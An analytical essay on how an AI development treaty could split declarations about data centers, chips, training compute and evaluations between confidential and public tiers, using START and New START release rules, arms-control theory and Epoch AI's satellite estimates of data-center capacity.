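# Dividing AI treaty declarations between confidential and public tiers

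## What START published, what it kept confidential, and the AI data in question

In arms control, a declaration is data that a state gives its treaty partners about its own activities or holdings. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) exchanged such declarations under two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. START I was signed in July 1991 and expired in December 2009. New START was signed in April 2010 and expired in February 2026. Under both treaties, each side sent the other an updated list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and the facilities where they were located, every six months. Part of the list was in a confidential tier, which only the treaty parties could read, and part was in a public tier. The treaties sorted items between the tiers through release rules, which set who could publish an item, when, and with whose consent.

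A treaty limiting AI development would also have to divide its declarations between public and confidential. The parties would want to know where each other's large data centers are, which chips they contain, how much computation went into a new model, what the model can do, and how much AI computing capacity the whole country has. Publishing all of this would create a list of targets, while publishing none of it would leave everyone outside the governments concerned to trust that the parties were complying. As far as public records show, no state had signed an AI treaty with declarations of this kind by December 2026, so there are only proposals and inferences for AI, whereas the START rules exist in writing.

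### What the two sides told each other

START I came with a Memorandum of Understanding that served as a database. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, it held the number, type and location of each side's launchers, missiles and bombers, plus support equipment, related facilities and the missiles' technical characteristics. Each side kept it current through notifications. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol*, each side had five days to report a change, with the coordinates of the location. For missiles on mobile launchers, the report also included data from the unique identifier, a serial mark that let inspectors match each missile to its entry.

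New START kept the database and simplified much of the rest, but it went further than START I in how it counted warheads. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the US Senate, explains that START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type, whereas the New START parties counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile.

*The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes how this detail exposes violations. Every missile outside a launcher is listed at a specific facility. If the other side spots one at an unlisted facility, or at a listed facility other than its own, that is a breach, regardless of how many missiles the state has in total. States also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so the other side knew when to look for it by satellite. Both treaties forbade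 the parties to interfere with each other's national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensing that a state uses to check its partner's declarations. Inspectors visited the bases to compare the entries with what was there.

One photograph can contradict an entry in such a database. To contradict a national total, a state would have to count everything.

### START I: release after three months

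Article VIII of START I allowed either side to immediately publish all data in the memorandum that was current as of 1 September 1990, including photographs (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*). Neither side could release coordinates or site diagrams unless both agreed. For later data, the parties only had to consult each other.

They reached a settlement on 4 May 1994, in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body where they handled questions about the treaty. The resulting annex, the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), goes through the notification formats one at a time. In the 2002 revision there are 153 of them, and each falls into one of three classes:

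- Never releasable: 24 formats. Among them are the accidental loss of a weapon, unique-identifier data for mobile missiles, notices of flight tests, requests that the other side display its bombers or mobile launchers in the open, and the parties' correspondence about the commission's sessions.
- Releasable after three months: 100 formats. The clock starts when the activity in the notice ends. The full memorandum data and every six-monthly update are here, as are new facilities, eliminations of weapons, and the throw-weight (roughly, the payload) of new missile types.
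- Releasable after three months unless the originating party objects: 29 formats. Most concern movement, such as a mobile launcher leaving its garrison, a dispersal of launchers into the field or a large bomber exercise. The state that sent the notice could hold it back for as long as it liked.

Some bans applied to all three classes. Neither side could ever publish the other's notifications in their original wording, the name or passport number of any person in them, or the geographic coordinates of any place. The parties also had to agree on the release class of any new kind of notification before using it. This last rule would suit an AI treaty well, since nobody negotiating one in 2026 could list every kind of data that will matter five years later.

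The annex doesn't explain how it sorts the data, but the logic is fairly clear. Holdings change slowly, and a three-month-old count of silos is little use to an attacker. Movements are more sensitive because past journeys can reveal a pattern, and the originator could veto the release of that data. The information kept permanently confidential consists of identifiers, which the inspection system needs to work, and details of accidents and disputes, which would mostly cause embarrassment.

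In practice, the two governments published less than the rules allowed. Hans Kristensen writes in *New START Data Exchange*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, that they issued summary totals twice a year but did not publish the fuller unclassified memorandum. He was told this was because Russia objected. The United States still provided copies on request, so for most of START I's life outsiders could get numbers for each weapon and facility on both sides.

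### New START: agreement first

New START turned the default around. The relevant text is Article VII, paragraphs 5 to 7, in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010):

- Under paragraph 5, a party may publish data it obtained through the treaty only after both sides agree in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the new treaty's version of the old commission. Each party remains free to publish data about its own weapons.
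- Under paragraph 6, coordinates, unique identifiers, site diagrams, and diagrams of coastlines and waters stay confidential unless the commission agrees otherwise. The wording is general, so it seems to bind a state even for its own coordinates.
- Under paragraph 7, either party may publish three totals for each side without asking: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads counted on them, and all launchers and bombers whether deployed or not.

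Paragraph 7 allowed both governments to publish but did not require it, and at first it was uncertain that either would. After the first exchange, a US official told Kristensen that the exchanges were classified and that even "very general numbers" would not be released for at least six months, if at all.

They did appear. These are the six public numbers for 1 March 2012, from the U.S. Department of State's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012), beside the limits that both sides had to meet by February 2018:

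| | United States | Russia | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 812 | 494 | 700 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,737 | 1,492 | 1,550 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed | 1,040 | 881 | 800 |

A newspaper reader could tell from these six numbers that the United States still had cuts to make on all three lines, and Russia only on the last. The reader could not use them to identify any base or individual missile.

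The same fact sheet breaks the US total of 812 down into 449 land-based missiles, 241 submarine missiles and 122 bombers. The treaty counts each bomber as one warhead, so the other 1,615 warheads were on 690 missiles, or about 2.3 per missile. Readers cannot do the same calculation for Russia from the public table, because it gives Russia's 494 only as a single figure. This difference is an effect of paragraph 5, under which the US government could publish its own breakdown whenever it chose but needed Russian consent to publish Russia's.

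Kristensen objected at the time that under the new regime the US and Russia would know more about each other while the rest of the world knew less, and that this would make it harder to draw other nuclear states into later treaties. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns people outside the treaty. Inspections relied on the confidential database and would have worked equally well if the public had seen nothing. His argument is probably stronger for AI, because a two-country AI treaty would leave out many states that have a stake in whether it holds and few means of their own to check.

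### The menu of release rules

Put the two treaties together and they give five rules that negotiators of an AI treaty could apply to any item.

| Release rule | Who can block publication | Where the treaties used it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Nobody | The September 1990 data; New START's three totals |
| After a delay | Nobody, once the delay is over | START I's six-monthly updates |
| After a delay, unless the originator objects | The state that supplied the data | Movements of mobile launchers under START I |
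| Only by agreement | Either party | The other side's itemized data under New START |
| Never | Everyone, until the parties rewrite the rule | Coordinates in START I notifications |

None of these rules requires anyone to publish. This mattered little while both governments chose to release the totals. An AI treaty that relies on published data to reassure outsiders might need to require publication ("shall") where New START only permits it ("may").

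Unlike missiles, which belong to governments, most large AI data centers belong to companies, so a government that declared them would be passing on commercial secrets. An AI treaty that left each state free to publish data about its own holdings would therefore also need a clause about the owner's consent.

### Five kinds of AI data

The items to sort are these.

- Data-center locations. A data center is a building or campus that houses computers together with their power supply and cooling. A state can declare its position as exact coordinates, as an address or merely as a region, so the precision is itself negotiable.
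- Chip inventories. An inventory lists the AI chips at a site by model and number, perhaps with a unique identifier for each. Chips differ in speed, so adding them up takes a common unit. One H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip with twice that capacity counts as two.
- Training-run compute. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The measure of its size is FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the count of single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication. (FLOP per second is a speed, and people confuse the two constantly.) An H100 can do roughly 10^15 of these steps per second in a number format common in training. A thousand H100s at full speed for a day would therefore do a little under 10^23 FLOP.
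- Results of capability evaluations. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. There is no common unit. A result may be a pass rate, a comparison with human experts, or a yes or no on whether the model has crossed some threshold.
- National compute totals. This is one figure, in H100-equivalents, for all the AI computing capacity that a state declares. The definition is simple; how to compute the figure is a harder matter.

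All five kinds of AI data have rough START counterparts, although this matching is an inference and no treaty contains it. Locations correspond to coordinates and inventories to the memorandum. A training run is an event, like a flight test. The national total clearly resembles the three New START totals. Evaluation results look most like telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios down during a test, which governments evidently grew less willing to share. START I required the testing side to broadcast telemetry openly and hand over the tapes, with exceptions for at most eleven flights a year. Under New START, the parties exchanged it only by mutual agreement, for an equal number of launches on each side and no more than five a year.

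The matching suggests a first guess, namely to publish the total and bargain over the rest. But the guess leans on weapons that differ from data centers in ways that matter. Armed forces guard missile silos, and engineers built them to survive attack, while a data center is a commercial building that depends on a power line. And the number of missiles in a field says nothing about how to make one. Some AI data might help a reader make, steal or use the thing they describe. So each item needs its own examination, and four tests cover the ground:

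- Verification: how far does the item help a treaty partner catch a false or missing declaration? A good way to ask this is to suppose that a state lied about the item, and to look for what would give the lie away.
- Public reassurance: what grounds would the published item give citizens and non-party states for believing that the treaty is kept?
- Targeting risk: how likely is it that the item helps someone attack, sabotage or break into a facility?
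- Proliferation risk: how likely is it that the item helps others acquire dangerous AI capabilities, or the chips to build them?

The tests bear on different decisions. Verification is mainly a reason to declare something, and a confidential declaration usually serves it as well as a public one. Publication does help when outside researchers can do some of the checking, for instance by comparing a published site list with commercial satellite images. Public reassurance is the reason to publish. Both risks arise in either tier, because a confidential item goes only to the treaty partner, who may still misuse it, while a published one is open to anyone, including criminals and uninvolved states.

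The risk of publishing a declaration should be measured by what it adds to information already public. If a local newspaper has printed a data center's address, repeating it in a treaty declaration gives an attacker almost nothing. The public also gains little beyond the state's signed confirmation, though that can be useful if the state is later found to have left something off the list.

### The 2025 proposals and the state of US-China talks

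Three texts from 2025, none of them a government's position, contain much of the concrete thinking on AI verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would cap the size of training runs and require monitoring of AI chips. Researchers at the University of Oxford wrote a long report on how states could verify each other's compliance with AI agreements. The "six layers" paper, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs.

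The governments are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs beyond such working arrangements. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was still not operational in mid-November and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The channel may still be important because declarations about AI would need a link similar to START's Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the standing offices that carried the treaty's notifications and had to acknowledge each message within an hour. For now, though, the channel's announced purpose is to report accidents and emergencies, and nobody has officially proposed that it carry inventories.

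The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the part of the announced agenda that comes closest to one of the five items. However, it concerns how to run evaluations, and a state can explain its methods without disclosing any results.

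Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention declarations or inspections. According to the same report, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that week, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. This makes chip inventories an awkward subject for the two countries, because an honest Chinese inventory would show the United States how well its export controls were working.

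On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to A News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". A two-party treaty on the START pattern might be acceptable to a government that opposes only globalist regulation, but hardly to one that opposes robust regulation. In both versions, Trump went on to reject anything that would control or stifle the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had already called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two presidents were due to meet for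 the fourth time that year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expected them to take up the unfinished business of tariffs.

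## Who reads the confidential declarations, and what they could do with them

Under START, the United States put the coordinates of its missile bases in the confidential tier, but it still gave the full list to Russia, the country most likely to target those bases.

A treaty between the United States and China that required AI declarations would work the same way. Marking an item confidential protects it from third parties but not from the treaty partner, which has the most to gain from misusing it. The risk of declaring an item therefore depends largely on what a rival could do with the data it needs to check compliance.

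### Enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not enough to invite attack

Arms control deals would save both sides money they spend on arms races, yet states rarely make them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspections can reveal more than compliance. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect.

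They build a model with two states. One might arm, and the other wants to monitor it (call them the host and the monitor). The argument runs as follows:

1. The host would gain by arming in secret, so it complies only if the monitor is likely enough to catch it. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
2. If the monitor's own satellites and spies reach the minimum, the two can make a deal without inspections.
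3. If they don't, the host has to open up, through inspections or declarations. That may improve the monitor's prospects in a war or an arms race.
4. Beyond some level of openness, the monitor would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum.
5. Where the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even if both sides want one.

The minimum comes from the condition that stops the host from cheating in secret:

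δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and k is the attempt's cost. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, is the weight of next period's payoffs relative to this period's. N is what the host could get from a conflict once it has armed, P is what it gets without a deal, and S is the total the two sides save by having a deal. The left side is the most the host can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the monitor finds out, either by catching the attempt or because the attempt succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. The right side is the host's expected gain from cheating.

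The maximum comes from a second condition:

1 + δF − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)P] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

F is what the monitor could get by attacking, or by arming in turn, while the host is still open, so it can rise with τ. The left side adds up what both states could get by breaking the deal, and the right side is all the value there is to share. (These versions are slightly simplified. P changes if the monitor would rather attack an open host than let the deal lapse.)

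This example uses invented numbers to show how the two conditions interact. Let δ be 0.9, so that the total to share is 10. Each attempt to arm uses up 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten. The host could get 6 from a conflict if armed, and gets 3 without a deal. Attacking a closed host would be worth 5 to the monitor, which would rather tolerate the arming. A deal then saves about 0.53, the total that arming attempts would be expected to use up. The first condition gives a minimum τ of about 0.29, so the monitor must catch at least about 29 percent of attempts in any one period. The second gives a maximum F of about 6.8. The deal holds if the inspections needed for that detection rate raise the value of an attack from 5 to 6, but fails if they raise it to 7.5.

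In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring never has to be perfect, which leaves room for an AI treaty to hold some data back. The model also implies that if openness gave the monitor no advantage, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from what the monitor learns beyond whether the other side is complying. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm, as the United States and China can.

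A good historical example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and US officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the negotiators narrowed the access inspectors would have, and the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that some cheating could go undetected.

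Openness can also expose a country's weaknesses. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low and its safety depended on keeping that secret. The great powers still managed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyard.

The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and the severity of the trade-off is partly a matter of opinion. In the missile talks, Soviet leaders changed their assessment of it after deciding that their military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence. They may equally have changed it because they had come to want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects more generally that sharing information safely matters only once both sides are open to an agreement. A good division of the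 declarations may therefore be necessary for an AI treaty but far from sufficient.

### How far the argument carries over to data centers

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when the limited activity is small, quick or easily mistaken for civilian work, because the monitor then has to look harder. It is also worse when the site contains other secrets.

Big AI data centers are fairly easy to detect because of their size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with around 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. The largest sites therefore resemble the battleships, and a state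 could check much of a declaration about them with national technical means.

A satellite photograph can't show what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the roof looks the same in both cases. Power use and network traffic give some clues, but Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The problem is closer to the interwar one with aircraft, where a factory could switch from civilian to military production and outsiders couldn't tell which it was doing.

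AI differs most from the older cases in the secrets held at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be fairly safe in a country with a free press where civilian firms own the sites. American data centers roughly fit that description, but a single building may contain an AI model's parameters, the code that trained it, customers' files and perhaps military work. An inspector who left with the parameters would have the AI model. Chinese sites may hold the same things, but China publishes less about itself, so Coe and Vaynman's model would predict more resistance to inspection there.

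Another difference is an inference from the model, not a claim in the paper. In the model, openness hurts the host only if the deal breaks down and the two sides fight or race. A stolen training method hurts the company that developed it even if the treaty lasts for decades, because the rival can use the method in permitted work. AI negotiators therefore have a reason for secrecy that has little to do with war.

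Attack is also a danger, and attackers struck data centers in 2026. But Scher and colleagues see some benefit in this exposure. They want states to gather their chips into declared facilities, partly so that others could disable the chips if a state broke the agreement. This makes some sense as deterrence, but it asks each government to give others the means to punish it. The second condition in Coe and Vaynman's model concerns cases where what a government hands over is worth too much to the other side.

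### The other state, a technical body, or everyone

One way out is to change who receives the data. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could look at everything and reveal only whether the state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off altogether. Negotiators have at least these options:

| Recipient of the declaration | What the rival learns | What both sides must believe |
|---|---|---|
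| The other state only | Everything declared | The rival will neither leak the data nor exploit them |
| A technical body that reports only conclusions | Whether the body found a violation | The body is fair, competent and hard to infiltrate |
| All parties | Everything declared | No member will leak or exploit the data |

START used the first option, which is simple and lets each state's intelligence service compare the declaration with everything else it knows. The third option spreads the same data more widely, and the least careful member limits how secure the data is.

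Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* makes the fullest case for a technical body. They argue that international organizations, which scholars usually praise for spreading information, should sometimes keep it secret. They are mainly concerned with a state that has intelligence about someone else's violation but keeps quiet to protect its spies. The state can give the details to an organization, which stores them securely, checks whether they are true and publishes only its conclusion. The organization needs good security and a reputation for being unbiased. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) applies the argument to nuclear intelligence.

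Their theory also covers companies' trade secrets, which makes it relevant to data centers. They explain why outsiders won't trust a conclusion that a state publishes on its own with the sensitive details removed. Outsiders know the state has a stake in the answer, and they can't check it without those details. A neutral body can make the conclusion credible.

Carnegie and Carson conclude from their interviews that such organizations rarely leak. But the people they interviewed work with these systems and may have reasons to think well of them, and a successful theft may never be discovered. One official conceded that member states expect a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organization's systems, though he still thought the system useful because it kept everyone else out. That is little reassurance for a treaty between the United States and China, two of the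 world's most capable intelligence powers. A system that kept out every other country but let in the rival would give the same protection as the confidential tier of START.

#### Chemical weapons and nuclear inspections

The most detailed rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Under the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW may require only the minimum data it needs for its work. The agreement for each facility specifies which areas inspectors may enter, what they may sample and how the site will store confidential information. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, which reproduces the annex, an inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Where necessary, staff must put the report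 into a less sensitive form before sending it outside the OPCW's secretariat.

Officials also grade each confidential item. OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) gives two main criteria, the damage disclosure could do and the advantage it could give to someone else, including a state. These are similar to the tests of targeting risk and proliferation risk for AI data. A commission handles disputes over breaches, under rules that the OPCW Preparatory Commission helped to draft.

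These rules limit what inspectors can take away from a visit, but the annex also requires the organization to pass each member's initial and annual declarations to the other members. An AI treaty that copied the chemical weapons rules would therefore protect trade secrets that inspectors see, but rival members would still receive anything written in a declaration.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, has a similar duty of secrecy. Scher and colleagues report that its standard agreement requires it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The agency also receives satellite images and documents from member states' intelligence services, which helped it in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment. Acton (2014), in *International Verification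 and Intelligence*, regards such sharing as critical to verification even though it creates risks for the intelligence agencies and the inspecting body. One such risk is that inspectors who regularly take information from a government will find it harder to convince others that they give nothing back.

#### The two readers in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council whose initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would collect the data and coordinate inspections. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, every party would send this body a register of its chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. Each party would update its register at least every 90 days.

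Article X tells the technical body to protect state and commercial secrets, and inspectors at suspected sites may pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. But another paragraph of the same article has the body give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including declarations, registers and inspection results, and states that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. In effect, those two countries exchange information bilaterally through the body, which serves as a neutral vault only against the other parties.

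This is deliberate. Neither power is likely to rely on an international official's judgement for its security, so each gets the raw data and runs its own check. That is probably realistic, but it means the draft gives up the main benefit of a technical body in the relationship where that benefit would be largest.

The draft protects some of the most sensitive material differently. For training runs that need approval, the parties must show the technical body's staff the code and training data, but staff may review them at the facility, under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve such a run in person, so the rival's inspectors would see the site, but they may not take data or storage devices away. The drafters would have to settle how this fits with the promise to withhold nothing from the two governments.

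### Inspectors and spies in Iraq and Iran

UNSCOM is the standard example of what can go wrong with a third party. The United Nations set up this special commission after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman, who rely largely on a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz, state as fact that the CIA penetrated inspection teams. They are more careful about the gravest charge, that the agency "reportedly" used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup against Saddam Hussein. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM at the end of the 1990s, denied that the commission had spied for any country. His denial and the charge of infiltration could both be true, since a government can place agents in a team without its leader's approval.

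The United States really was trying to overthrow Saddam, and he really did fear the inspectors. In captured recordings, he and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so a thorough search had to include them, but he also lived there. The security office responsible for hiding the weapons programs also oversaw his bodyguards. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved places of this kind.

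Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, according to the investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. It is hard to know whether the war would have been avoided, since the United States also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. But the episode shows that a state may refuse inspections to protect a secret that has nothing to do with the treaty, and that its refusal will look just like cheating.

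Carnegie and Carson found the same ambiguity in a trade dispute. South Korea refused to give the European Union its shipbuilders' input costs, calling them commercially sensitive, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that was the real reason. Outsiders would have the same trouble judging an AI company's reason for refusing to show inspectors its training code.

The Iranian case is more recent and less clear. Coe and Vaynman had noted that the 2015 nuclear deal covered reactors and centrifuge plants closely but left out military bases, and argued that access to the bases might have given the United States targeting information. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel and of preparing the ground for the attack with a critical report two weeks earlier. The agency's director general, Rafael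 Grossi, stood by the report and denied that it had given cover for military action.

The timing of the report is documented, but the claims that inspection data reached Israel or helped anyone choose a target are allegations, and both attackers had extensive intelligence of their own. Yet Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency within two weeks of the first strikes. A technical body for AI would face the same problem after any attack on a declared data center. It would have to prove that its files played no part, which is close to impossible if the attacker already knew the address.

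### What to do with data the rival shouldn't have

Moving an item from the public tier to the confidential one does not keep it from the rival. If the item would be dangerous in the rival's hands, the parties have to leave it out of the declaration, make it less precise, or let inspectors see it without taking it away.

Leaving things out is the safest choice for the host and the most likely to cause suspicion. The parties can reduce the suspicion by agreeing in the treaty on what nobody has to declare. Other parties can infer nothing from a refusal negotiated in advance, whereas Iraq refused site by site, in the middle of a crisis. Scher and colleagues move cautiously in this direction by allowing less physical access and more automated checks at facilities that are sensitive for national security, though they admit that other parties may find this unfair.

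A state can blur a detail when the treaty limit doesn't depend on it, for example by reporting a region instead of coordinates or a range instead of a count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a technical version for chips. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its responses would limit how far away it could be, which might reveal only its general location. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to identify itself, and Scher and Thiergart think it probably requires better security than existing chips have. Blurring also makes verification harder because inspectors can't inspect a whole region, so the parties would need a way to request the exact address when something looks wrong.

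The on-site method suits material that inspectors must examine in full but don't need to keep, such as training code. It works less well for anything they can memorize, such as a building's layout or the position of its power lines, and the experience in Iraq suggests that each side should assume some inspectors report to an intelligence service. Instruments can limit what inspectors learn. The missile sensor of the 1980s gave them the answer to one question and recorded nothing else of value, and cryptographic methods may be able to do something similar for computer records.

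The confidential tier is suitable only for data that the rival already knows or can do little harm with, but that a criminal group, a terrorist or a third state could use. A serial number may qualify, but the exact position of a backup generator at an unpublicized site doesn't, unless the rival's satellites have already found it.

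## Data-center locations

A state can declare a data center's location at several levels of detail. From the vaguest to the most precise, it could report:

- that the site exists, as one entry in a count
- its district, such as an American county or a Chinese prefecture
- its coordinates
- its building plan, including power supply and cooling
- which hall inside holds which chips.

START's negotiators agreed to share coordinates with the treaty partner but not with the public. That rule may not suit data centers, because outsiders have already mapped many of the largest ones.

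### How much outsiders have already mapped

The most detailed public record is an open database from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database in November 2025. A year later, the database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity that goes to the computers rather than to cooling and other overheads. Texas has 15 of the sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The five largest are all in the United States.

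In early November 2026 the database covered about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at 44 percent in mid-September, so the team seems to be adding sites only about as fast as the industry adds capacity. A site may be missing from the database without being secret, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out facilities that opened before 2024 and is more likely to miss those below 100 megawatts (MW).

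The researchers usually start from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, which often gives only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and quickly recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

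Large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Local permits provide much of the remaining information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may include the address, the owner, the number of generators and even blueprints.

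Some details of data centers' building plans are public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the Memphis utility published an annotated satellite image of xAI's Colossus site, marking two substations and their capacities. Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that its Ajman site would have 20 halls of 5 MW each. Images taken before the roof goes on can show the foundations, which an analyst might use to estimate the number of rows of equipment.

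Outsiders know less about data centers in China, where fewer permits are available online, but they still know a fair amount. The Federation of American Scientists published the coordinates of an Alibaba data center in Zhangjiakou. The trade outlet Forkast reported about 89 data centers in the single district of Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, though it is unclear from that count how many run AI chips. Epoch AI has tracked one large Huawei site in the same region building by building.

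### From a site's power to its chips

Satellites can't photograph the chips, so Epoch AI works from the cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which means the amount of cooling indicates the amount of power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The model was tested on a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to a capacity of about 212 MW.

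The next step goes from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover everything else that uses electricity, such as memory, ordinary processors and networking. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each gives the site's total speed. Epoch AI then divides this by 1.979 × 10^15, the number of 8-bit operations an H100 can do per second, to get H100-equivalents.

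Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to the site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and three buildings were running by August 2026. The researchers inferred that they were running partly from blurred colors on the cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. Epoch AI estimates 170 MW of IT power.

For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes by default that IT power is 1.74 times what the AI chips draw, so about 98 of the 170 MW would go to the chips. The researchers believe these are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and they also allow for empty racks. They estimate 1.60 × 10^20 operations per second, which, divided by the H100's speed, gives about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

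Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For Horinger, that means 121 to 238 MW, or about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if the researchers are right about the chips. A comparison of five sites shows that the type of chip can matter even more than the error in power. The last column is calculated by division, and the Omaha figures are from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

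| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Google, Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity. Using the rates in this table, someone who knew that Horinger had 170 MW but didn't know which chips it used could estimate its capacity at anywhere from 81,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents.

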